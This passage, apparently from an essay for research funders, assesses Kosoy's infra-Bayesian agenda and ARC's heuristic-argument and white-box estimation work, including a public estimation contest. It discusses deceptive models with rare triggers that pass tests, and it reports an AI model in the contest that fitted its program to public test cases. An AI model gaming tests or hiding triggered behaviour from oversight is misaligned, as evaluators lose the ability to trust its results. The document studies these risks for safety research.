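Kosoy calls the informal design Physicalist Superimitation. The AI would consider many hypotheses about the universe. Under each one, it would identify all the agents, work out which is its user, infer what the user wants and try to bring that about. If the AI started up in a room with the user, for example, the user would be the agent with the closest two-way influence on it. It would infer the user's goals only from the time before it began to affect the user, so it would gain nothing by changing the user's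 mind. Kosoy says the case for a general theory of agents does not depend on this design.

Some of the middle steps have already needed repairs. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its goals, apart from differences too small to affect what it does. She later added a note that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. The 2021 framework also could not represent an agent that wants to prevent a computation from running, which would be a serious fault if the computation simulated someone in pain. Around the end of 2024, she called this problem "by far the biggest issue with the framework" and reported a proposed solution.

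People often ask Kosoy why a particular subproblem matters for alignment. She answers that every fundamental question about agents matters. She argues that if an AI lacks some aspect of agency that people don't understand, it will probably be too weak to protect humanity, and if it has that aspect, it will probably be unaligned. This argument would support research on almost anything about agents, so it can't help a funder choose among the eighteen research directions in her article.

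### What outsiders could check by 2026

The best public evidence for the mathematics is that it met a goal Kosoy had announced in advance. In 2023 she suggested extending her results to cover work by Tian and colleagues, who were outside her programme and had studied how agents learn while playing against others. Appel and Kosoy did so two years later, and their bound grows in proportion to √T instead of T^⅔, where T is the number of episodes. For a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^⅔ is 10,000. Their paper also improves on a result about a simpler kind of problem, but that result came from Kosoy's own *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), so the improvement is weaker evidence of how the programme compares with other people's work.

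University researchers in learning theory can judge such results without knowing anything about alignment, so this part of the programme is not one of Nguyen's cognitive islands. The officer could ask Tian or a colleague whether the theorems are correct and new, but they probably couldn't tell her whether the results would help make AI safe.

In May 2026 Aryal and colleagues published the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, along with its code, and a workshop at a reinforcement learning conference accepted their paper. The fifteen researchers worked together through a training scheme for AI safety researchers, and none of them belonged to Kosoy's group. In their main experiment, one slot machine pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent has to find out which is which. In "risky" worlds, the agent also has a small chance of losing 1,000 points when it plays the better-paying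 machine. Aryal and colleagues measured regret in the usual way.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that assumes 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that assumes 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian that assumes 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong estimate of the risk, and no better than one with the right estimate. When nearly all worlds were safe, its caution led it to play the worse machine in about 99 rounds out of 100, for a regret of 39.6. The experiment shows that people can turn the theory into a program, at least for tiny problems. It does not test the situation that motivated the theory, because every agent had the true world among its hypotheses.

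The programme has also been hard to join. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) uses notation that is now obsolete, so its authors no longer recommend it to beginners. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page lists a job advertisement from March 2022 for someone to help communicate the theory, and a "very non-technical explanation" from April 2023. In January 2025, the *Announcement* offered a six-week online introduction to the background mathematics, taught by Gergely Szucs, who had worked with Kosoy for two years. Gelb's series, which MIRI commissioned, followed that May.

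The research programme has also been short of money. In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, Kosoy (2025) invited mathematicians to work on what she called "our last best chance" of solving the technical problem. She planned to accept two to four people and described interest as "modest", but cancelled the mentorship programme for lack of funding and mentored through an existing fellowship in 2026 instead. Her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), consists of her and Alexander Appel. Kosoy says in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that they spent about $400,000 in a year, with money from ARIA, MIRI and three other sources. That page appealed for money to hire a third researcher and raised nothing. This failure is weak evidence against the research programme, because nobody commented on the appeal and potential donors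 may never have evaluated it.

Kosoy's plan contains few dates. She ended the 2023 article with "See you all in 2028" and added "I hope" in a footnote. In her review of progress around the end of 2024, she promised papers on regret bounds and on a problem called ambiguous online learning. Her list of publications now includes both. She also wrote that the search for a language to describe large, structured worlds was "still very much open". The officer could ask what has happened to that search since, because the later steps depend on it.

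### Doubts about neural networks

In spring 2025 the alignment theorist Abram Demski suggested in an online discussion that researchers should develop safer technology that AI companies could switch to, and mentioned scaling up infra-Bayesianism as one possible route. Another researcher replied that any version able to compete with today's language models would probably be a small change to how developers train them, to make them more cautious about unfamiliar situations, and that few of the theorems would then carry over. He was especially doubtful that results for worlds without traps would help anyone build a safe agent from a language model.

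Kosoy answered that she did not usually see building safer language-model agents as a viable route to aligned AI. She thought people needed a theory of agents before they could be confident about which approaches were promising. The other researcher agreed that alignment needs a more rigorous theory but doubted that anyone could complete one soon, if at all. Kosoy explained that she meant "complete" in the way that information theory is complete, since engineers can use it even though it still has open questions. She thought it more likely than not that people had over fifteen years. AI has advanced so quickly since then that her estimate looks optimistic. A funder who expects much less time should value the programme less.

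In her 2023 article, she was more open to a connection with neural networks, and thought it plausible that deep learning already does much of what her theory is meant to explain. But she gave the subject low priority, partly because many academics already study it and partly because a breakthrough might help people build more powerful AI. She asked researchers who work on it to be ready to censor themselves.

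In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy also describes a possible "imitation plateau", where systems like GPT might learn to imitate people well enough to reach roughly human ability, then stall because they lacked the algorithms needed to go further. No such plateau has appeared. Developers now also train models by rewarding them for correct answers, and Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with one of those models, Claude. Kosoy presented the plateau only as a possibility, so its absence hardly counts against her theory, but it does suggest that developers can get a long way without the theory.

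Rapid progress could also help her programme. One mathematically minded reader of the 2023 article suggested that large numbers of automated alignment researchers might solve the problems on her list. Another liked the agenda but thought people overrated this kind of theory compared with automating research. The two views are compatible, and a funder can now test the first cheaply by paying for AI models to work on a few of the listed conjectures, as Lorell did with his.

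### Reasons that researchers won't disclose

When the other researcher raised practical versions of infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy said she did not want to speculate about them in public because doing so seemed "exfohazardous", meaning that spreading the information could be dangerous. He accepted this but said it meant the conversation could not make meaningful progress. An outsider who wants to know whether the theory is useful faces the same obstacle.

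Her reason may be a good one, since someone who knew how to make AI learn much faster might be right to keep quiet about it. But Kosoy did not claim to have valuable ideas, and a theorist with no practical ideas could give the same answer, so the officer should not take her refusal as a sign that she has them.

Secrecy can, however, make a lack of public results weaker evidence against a programme. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 20% chance that a programme has a practical application. If 60% of programmes with an application would show it publicly, and she sees nothing, she should lower her estimate to 9%. If only 10% would show it, because they fear misuse, she should lower it only to 18%. The lack of public results doesn't justify an estimate above 20% in either case. If she gave extra credit for secret results, every applicant would have a reason to hint at having some.

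She also has to consider that if the theory could help people build more powerful AI, the grant might hasten the danger it is supposed to reduce. An applicant who keeps results secret for this reason should be able to explain who decides what to publish, and what the group would do if it discovered something that could help build such AI.

A trusted reviewer can sometimes see the secret work, as Christiano and Dewey saw logical induction before MIRI published it. This works only if the reviewer is competent, independent of the applicants and free to tell the funder that the work is poor.

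Applicants who won't show their work to anyone can still record an idea by publishing a cryptographic hash of a document that describes it. The hash is a short code that anyone can recalculate from the document but that doesn't reveal its contents. If another group publishes the idea three years later, the applicants can release the document to prove they had it first. They should also say how many documents they have hashed, since otherwise they could hash twenty guesses and release only the one that turned out to be right.

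Kosoy's secrecy is fairly narrow. She publishes her theorems and conjectures but holds back material on how they might apply to practical AI, where the public evidence is weakest. The officer could get some of that evidence without asking for anything dangerous. Kosoy has written that she would want a detailed mathematical theory "with the modeling assumptions validated by computational experiments" before she trusted an AI. The officer could ask her to name one of those assumptions, an experiment on an existing model that would test it, and the result that would make her abandon the assumption.

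## Heuristic arguments: ARC's move to a public contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has gone further than the other three programmes in testing its mathematics in public. In June 2026 it invited anyone to beat its algorithm at predicting the average output of a neural network. The contest grew out of a much vaguer aim that ARC set out in 2022.

### Reasoning that is weaker than proof

Rough calculations that treat facts as unrelated often lead mathematicians to believe things they can't prove. For example, one whole number in four is divisible by 4 and one in six is divisible by 6. Someone who knows of no connection between these facts should guess that 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24 of whole numbers are divisible by both. If they then learn that both kinds of number are even, they should revise the guess. Half of whole numbers are even, and of those, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, so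 the new guess is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12, which is correct.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. It is deductive, because it starts from the structure of the problem instead of a sample of numbers, but unlike a proof, it can be overturned by a further argument. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), ARC's researchers looked for exact rules for such arguments, which they hoped to use to explain the behaviour of neural networks too complicated for anyone to prove much about. ARC has described this as combining formal verification (proving that software works) with the study of what goes on inside a network. Computers would find and use the explanations, which might be as large as the network itself and impossible for people to read.

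*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) gives an example of the problem. A bank trains a model to predict what its security cameras will show. If a burglar tampers with a camera, the model may correctly predict a normal picture, even though it has information that something is wrong. With an explanation of why the model usually predicts a normal picture, researchers might be able to tell that this time the reason is different. ARC also wanted to estimate the probability of harmful outputs that are too rare to turn up in testing. The visitor found the problem philosophically sensible but had trouble thinking of experiments to run on existing models.

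### Objections from people who had worked there

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. He then published three essays about the obstacles to those plans. ARC supported him in writing the essays and publicised them on its blog.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that a network simply learns from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people do, and nothing inside the model explains why a man of that name became president. Any explanation has to assume some facts of this kind. But an explanation that also assumes the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to is useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi could not see how ARC would decide which facts an explanation may assume.

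He also doubted that an automated search for explanations would focus on the right things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. The search might use up its budget rediscovering gravity before it reached the part of the model that might contain deception. One reader replied that ordinary training already handles a similar choice between memorising facts and deriving them. Another participant was not persuaded, because training only has to make a model perform well, whereas ARC's search would have to uncover scheming that doesn't affect performance.

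ARC's plans also rely on the idea that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. The possible exception that most worried Matolcsi was the Hadamard conjecture, a fairly simple statement that mathematicians overwhelmingly expect to be true. He and his colleagues had looked for a simple reason to believe it and found none.

Matolcsi put the chance of the full plan working at about 0% and reported that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. If success would be worth £100 million to the officer's foundation, these estimates lead to opposite decisions about a £3 million grant, even before she considers how much difference one grant would make.

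Another critic, a mathematically trained researcher, had spent about three months at ARC on a trial. At first he saw no reason to expect a single theory to cover both logic and statistics. He pointed out that DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, but this doesn't mean a grand theory combines their subjects. He changed his mind after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He now thinks ARC has found a real question in asking which features of a program's code explain why it does something a random program almost never would. But he expects encryption to limit the answers, since a program's behaviour can depend on a secret key that nobody can discover by reading the code. He also thought ARC's results were not yet exciting enough to show the approach was productive.

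Both critics had trouble understanding what they were criticising. Matolcsi delayed his essays for more than a year because he wanted to describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who knew it best, but he never managed to. The other critic set out to find the best case for ARC's ideas and later decided he had missed a basic part of them. Collins learned to talk like a gravitational-wave physicist by spending years among physicists, but fifteen months inside ARC were not enough for Matolcsi. An officer who hires an adviser with only a few weeks to spare should not expect a confident verdict on a programme like this.

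An ARC researcher replied to Matolcsi that, in their personal opinion, the best case for the work rested on an intermediate goal rather than on the full plan or a lucky by-product. The goal was a theory of heuristic arguments good enough that people could "convincingly apply it to neural networks", which the researcher thought would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even this goal required ARC to decide which learned facts need no explanation. After thinking it over, the researcher agreed that Matolcsi was "basically right". The claim that the theory would be "useful for something" is little more than the argument that Rice and Manheim call incidental utility.

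In 2026 another ARC researcher gave a bolder reply. ARC now holds that everything a network computes has an explanation, and that only facts about the outside world can be taken as given. For example, an estimator should be able to work out from a chess model's internals how much losing its queen lowers the model's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than someone who plays out many games. The researcher admitted that this makes the plan look more ambitious, but called the new answers "less ambiguous, more falsifiable". Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

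### Competing with random sampling

ARC's answers became more falsifiable because it adopted a new target in 2025. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes the aim as estimating a network's average output more accurately than random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the outputs. If the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, the average is the probability of a catastrophe, and developers could train the model to reduce that probability.

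Sampling is impractical for estimating the probability of extremely rare catastrophes. In ARC's example, a catastrophe happens only if three independent events occur together, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by sampling alone would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who understood this structure could instead estimate each event's probability with about a million runs and multiply the results, using about three million runs in total.

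This works only if the events are independent. Suppose one input in a billion contains a trigger that makes all three happen. Each event then has a probability of 1.001 in a million instead of 1, and nobody would notice the difference in three million runs. But the true probability of a catastrophe is about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. The theorist who assumed that an AI agent could not recognise inspection days made a similar mistake. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the aim as breaking a model into pieces that "can't conspire against you". The difficult part of ARC's method would therefore be establishing from the model's workings that there is no such trigger.

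ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that an estimator of the right kind can always do at least as well as sampling. Let M(x) be the network's output on a random input x, and let G be the estimate of its average. The estimator receives the network and an explanation of its structure, which can be no longer than roughly the size of the network. For every tolerance ε > 0, the principle requires that:

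1. calculating G takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times;
2. (G − average of M(x))² ≤ ε² × variance of M(x);
3. the estimator is "mechanistic".

If ε is 0.01, the estimator has about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network would take. If the network outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25, so the estimate must be within √(0.0001 × 0.25) = 0.005 of the true average. As stated here, an explanation could meet this requirement by containing the answer. ARC's full version prevents this by giving the network a second input, c, and requiring the estimates to be accurate on average over random values of c. A short explanation usually can't list the answer for every value of c because there are far too many.

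Sampling already meets the first two conditions on average, so everything new in the principle depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator works from the network's structure, without extrapolating from the cases it has examined to those it hasn't. Suppose a rough argument gives 0 as a network's average output, but the network outputs 1 on the first hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for the pattern would count only the hundred known cases. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, its estimate would be 100/2¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. ARC does not want an estimator to rely on a good test record, perverse as this seems, because a deceptive model might behave well on every test and badly elsewhere.

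ARC says its researchers' opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide their work. That may be true, but an outsider would need to ask them whether a given method qualifies.

ARC spent part of 2026 looking for a formal substitute for a definition of "mechanistic". The average squared error of sampling after n runs is proportional to 1/n, so the sum of these errors over all n grows without limit. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator whose errors have a finite sum, which would make it strictly better than sampling. If the conjecture had held, AI systems could have searched for estimators with this property. On 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved one version of the conjecture, which makes the main version very likely false.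 They verified the counterexample in Lean.

The counterexample came after about six months of work, just as ARC was preparing to publish. Hilton and colleagues say that it only slightly reduces their confidence in the matching sampling principle. They call the person-year of effort a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the time, because they could have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of settling such a formal problem. The conjecture was also an imperfect substitute, because methods that run a network on evenly spread inputs instead of random ones often beat sampling in the same way, and ARC does not consider them mechanistic.

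### What ARC achieved with random networks

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) clearest success so far is with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer of units feeds the next. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* summarises a May 2026 paper on networks whose weights (the strengths of the connections between units) are random, as they are before training. The paper's algorithm estimates a network's average output without running the network.

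The calculation for a single unit is easy. Suppose a unit's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unit passes on positive values but outputs 0 for negative ones. Its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. The next layer adds up the outputs of many such units, and the totals are nearly but not exactly normal. ARC's algorithm passes a summary of the signals from layer to layer. The summary contains averages, variances, correlations and further statistics called cumulants, which describe more complicated departures from the normal distribution.

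For networks of a fixed depth with n units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while ARC's algorithm takes time proportional to at most n/ε². The algorithm is therefore faster when the layers are wide enough. In ARC's tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions were more accurate than sampling at amounts of computation spanning a factor of ten million, and sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Their advantage was even larger for rare events. With about as much arithmetic as N samples require, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, which sampling cannot do.

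On a real computer, the algorithm often takes longer than sampling, because ARC has not tried to make it run fast. It also performs poorly on deep networks and relies on the weights being random. ARC likens the result to the first step in a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the calculation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach that month to several other mathematical problems, none of which involved anything learned.

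### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) opened the problem to the public on 2 June. ARC ran the contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts such competitions. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average output of each unit in the last layer. The organisers compare these estimates with averages from a very large number of runs of the network.

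AIcrowd scores each program by multiplying its mean squared error by the share of the computing budget it uses, with a minimum set for that share. Lower scores are better. A software tool counts each program's arithmetic, so faster hardware gives no advantage. Entrants may use any method, including sampling. The organisers expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic but said "the leaderboard will decide". An outsider could check this forecast against the results, as Lakatos wanted people to do with novel predictions.

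The networks in the warm-up round had eight hidden layers of 256 units. The leading entries appeared to be variants of ARC's algorithm, with small trained networks added to improve the estimates. ARC increased the depth to 32 layers for Phase 1, which carried $50,000 in prizes, because it knew that its methods scaled badly with depth and wanted to leave room for improvement. The best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

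skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, replaced random inputs with a fixed set of evenly spread ones. The set is the same for every network, so choosing it requires no understanding of the network in question. Other entrants refined the idea. jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, used AI to help survey the entrants' published accounts, including two from a group called Team Puffi. The table compares four public scores.

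| Phase 1 method | Score, in millionths (lower is better) | Compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 0.647 | – |
| skye_nygaard: evenly spread inputs | 0.155 | 4.2 times better |
| Team Puffi: evenly spread inputs, plus a correction calculated from the weights | 0.091 | 7.1 times better |
| Team Puffi: an improved version of ARC's algorithm | 1.65 | 2.6 times worse |

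On a common set of networks, Team Puffi's improved version had 77% less error than the form of ARC's algorithm it was based on. The original would probably have lost to plain sampling by more, though it needed less computation, which might have made up some of the difference. ARC's ideas were still of some use, because Team Puffi's better entry used a similar calculation through the first nine layers to make a correction that reduced the error by about 18%.

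These comparisons cover only the entries that people chose to describe. *A technique census of Phase 1*, the forum post that began jamesrahenry's survey, cites an entrant who examined 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 had beaten the entrant's own, nearly all of them with no public explanation of how they worked. The post observes that "score prizes reward silence". The two best scores were far better than any published method could explain, and they disappeared from the public ranking after a final rescoring. jamesrahenry notes that their removal did not explain how they had been achieved.

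Some entrants may also have tuned their programs to the test. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a reader pointed out a submission that used varying amounts of arithmetic on the 50 public networks but exactly the same amount on every private one. That difference would be very unlikely by chance. The organisers had planned for this by basing the prize rankings on new networks that no entrant had seen.

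AI did much of the entrants' work, with the organisers' encouragement. One entrant reported that AI models had done almost all the research, including thinking of the ideas and running the experiments. When the entrant's score suddenly improved, a second model found that the first had fitted the program to the public test cases. The entrant later considered learning the subject from the models but decided it wasn't worthwhile. A contest like this can evidently produce a better program without anyone understanding more. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* says prize winners must release their code, so other people can at least study the winning methods.

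For Phase 2, which offered $100,000, AIcrowd switched to networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units to make ARC's type of method more competitive. It gave this reason openly, and ARC's theorem had implied an advantage only in wide networks. But a win for ARC's approach would be weaker evidence than one in Phase 1, because the organisers had changed the test after seeing which methods lost. AIcrowd also banned any computation that its counting tool could not measure. Submissions closed on 17 October and winners were due to be announced on 15 November, but official results for either phase do not seem to have appeared by early December.

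### From random networks to trained ones

The contest let outsiders see ARC's method lose to contestants' methods without following any mathematics. None of the other three programmes has offered such a clear comparison. The contest also quickly showed how badly ARC's algorithm performs as depth increases, although ARC had already called this the algorithm's main weakness.

But the contest covers only the simplest case of estimation, because its networks are random and untrained. Training adds structure that ARC's algorithm does not look for, and an estimator for a trained network would need an explanation of that structure. For a random network, the explanation can be empty. The contest therefore leaves out the part of the plan that Matolcsi doubted most. In Winer's account, ARC also needs ways to identify structure as training adds it, to handle real-world inputs such as people's messages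 to ChatGPT, and to define good behaviour mathematically.

One reader asked ARC what supported its bet that methods for random networks would lead to methods for trained ones. ARC cited philosophical reasoning, examples where the matching sampling principle seems to hold, and the lack of compelling counterexamples. It said the choice of research direction was a judgement call. An ARC researcher added that trained networks have all the messiness of random ones and more. If good methods for random networks turn out to be impossible, ARC would like to find out early and give up the project.

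This is a good reason to start with random networks, but it means that failure with them would be more informative than success. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 10% chance that ARC's approach will eventually work on trained networks. She gives ARC a 90% chance of first succeeding with random networks if the approach will eventually work on trained ones, and a 60% chance if it won't. Success with random networks should then raise her estimate only from 10% to 14%, while failure should lower it to about 3%.

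A score can also replace the goal it was meant to serve. ARC set out to explain why networks behave as they do, but the main prizes go to whoever gets the most accurate numbers by any means. This is a version of Wentworth's streetlight worry, and ARC tried to guard against it by offering a separate prize in each phase for the idea that most improves understanding. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code written by AI. But ARC awards these prizes at its discretion, so outsiders again have to trust its judgement.

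If ARC applied to the officer for a grant, she could ask for a test that is just as easy to score but closer to the danger she cares about. An independent team would use ordinary training to produce several small networks, some of which give a harmful output in response to a rare trigger. Only the team would know how often the trigger appears. ARC would receive the weights and estimate the probability of the harmful output in each network, using no more computing than a few million runs would need. If the trigger appeared once in a billion inputs, sampling with that much computing would almost certainly miss it. The officer could then check whether ARC's estimates identified the networks that have the trigger.
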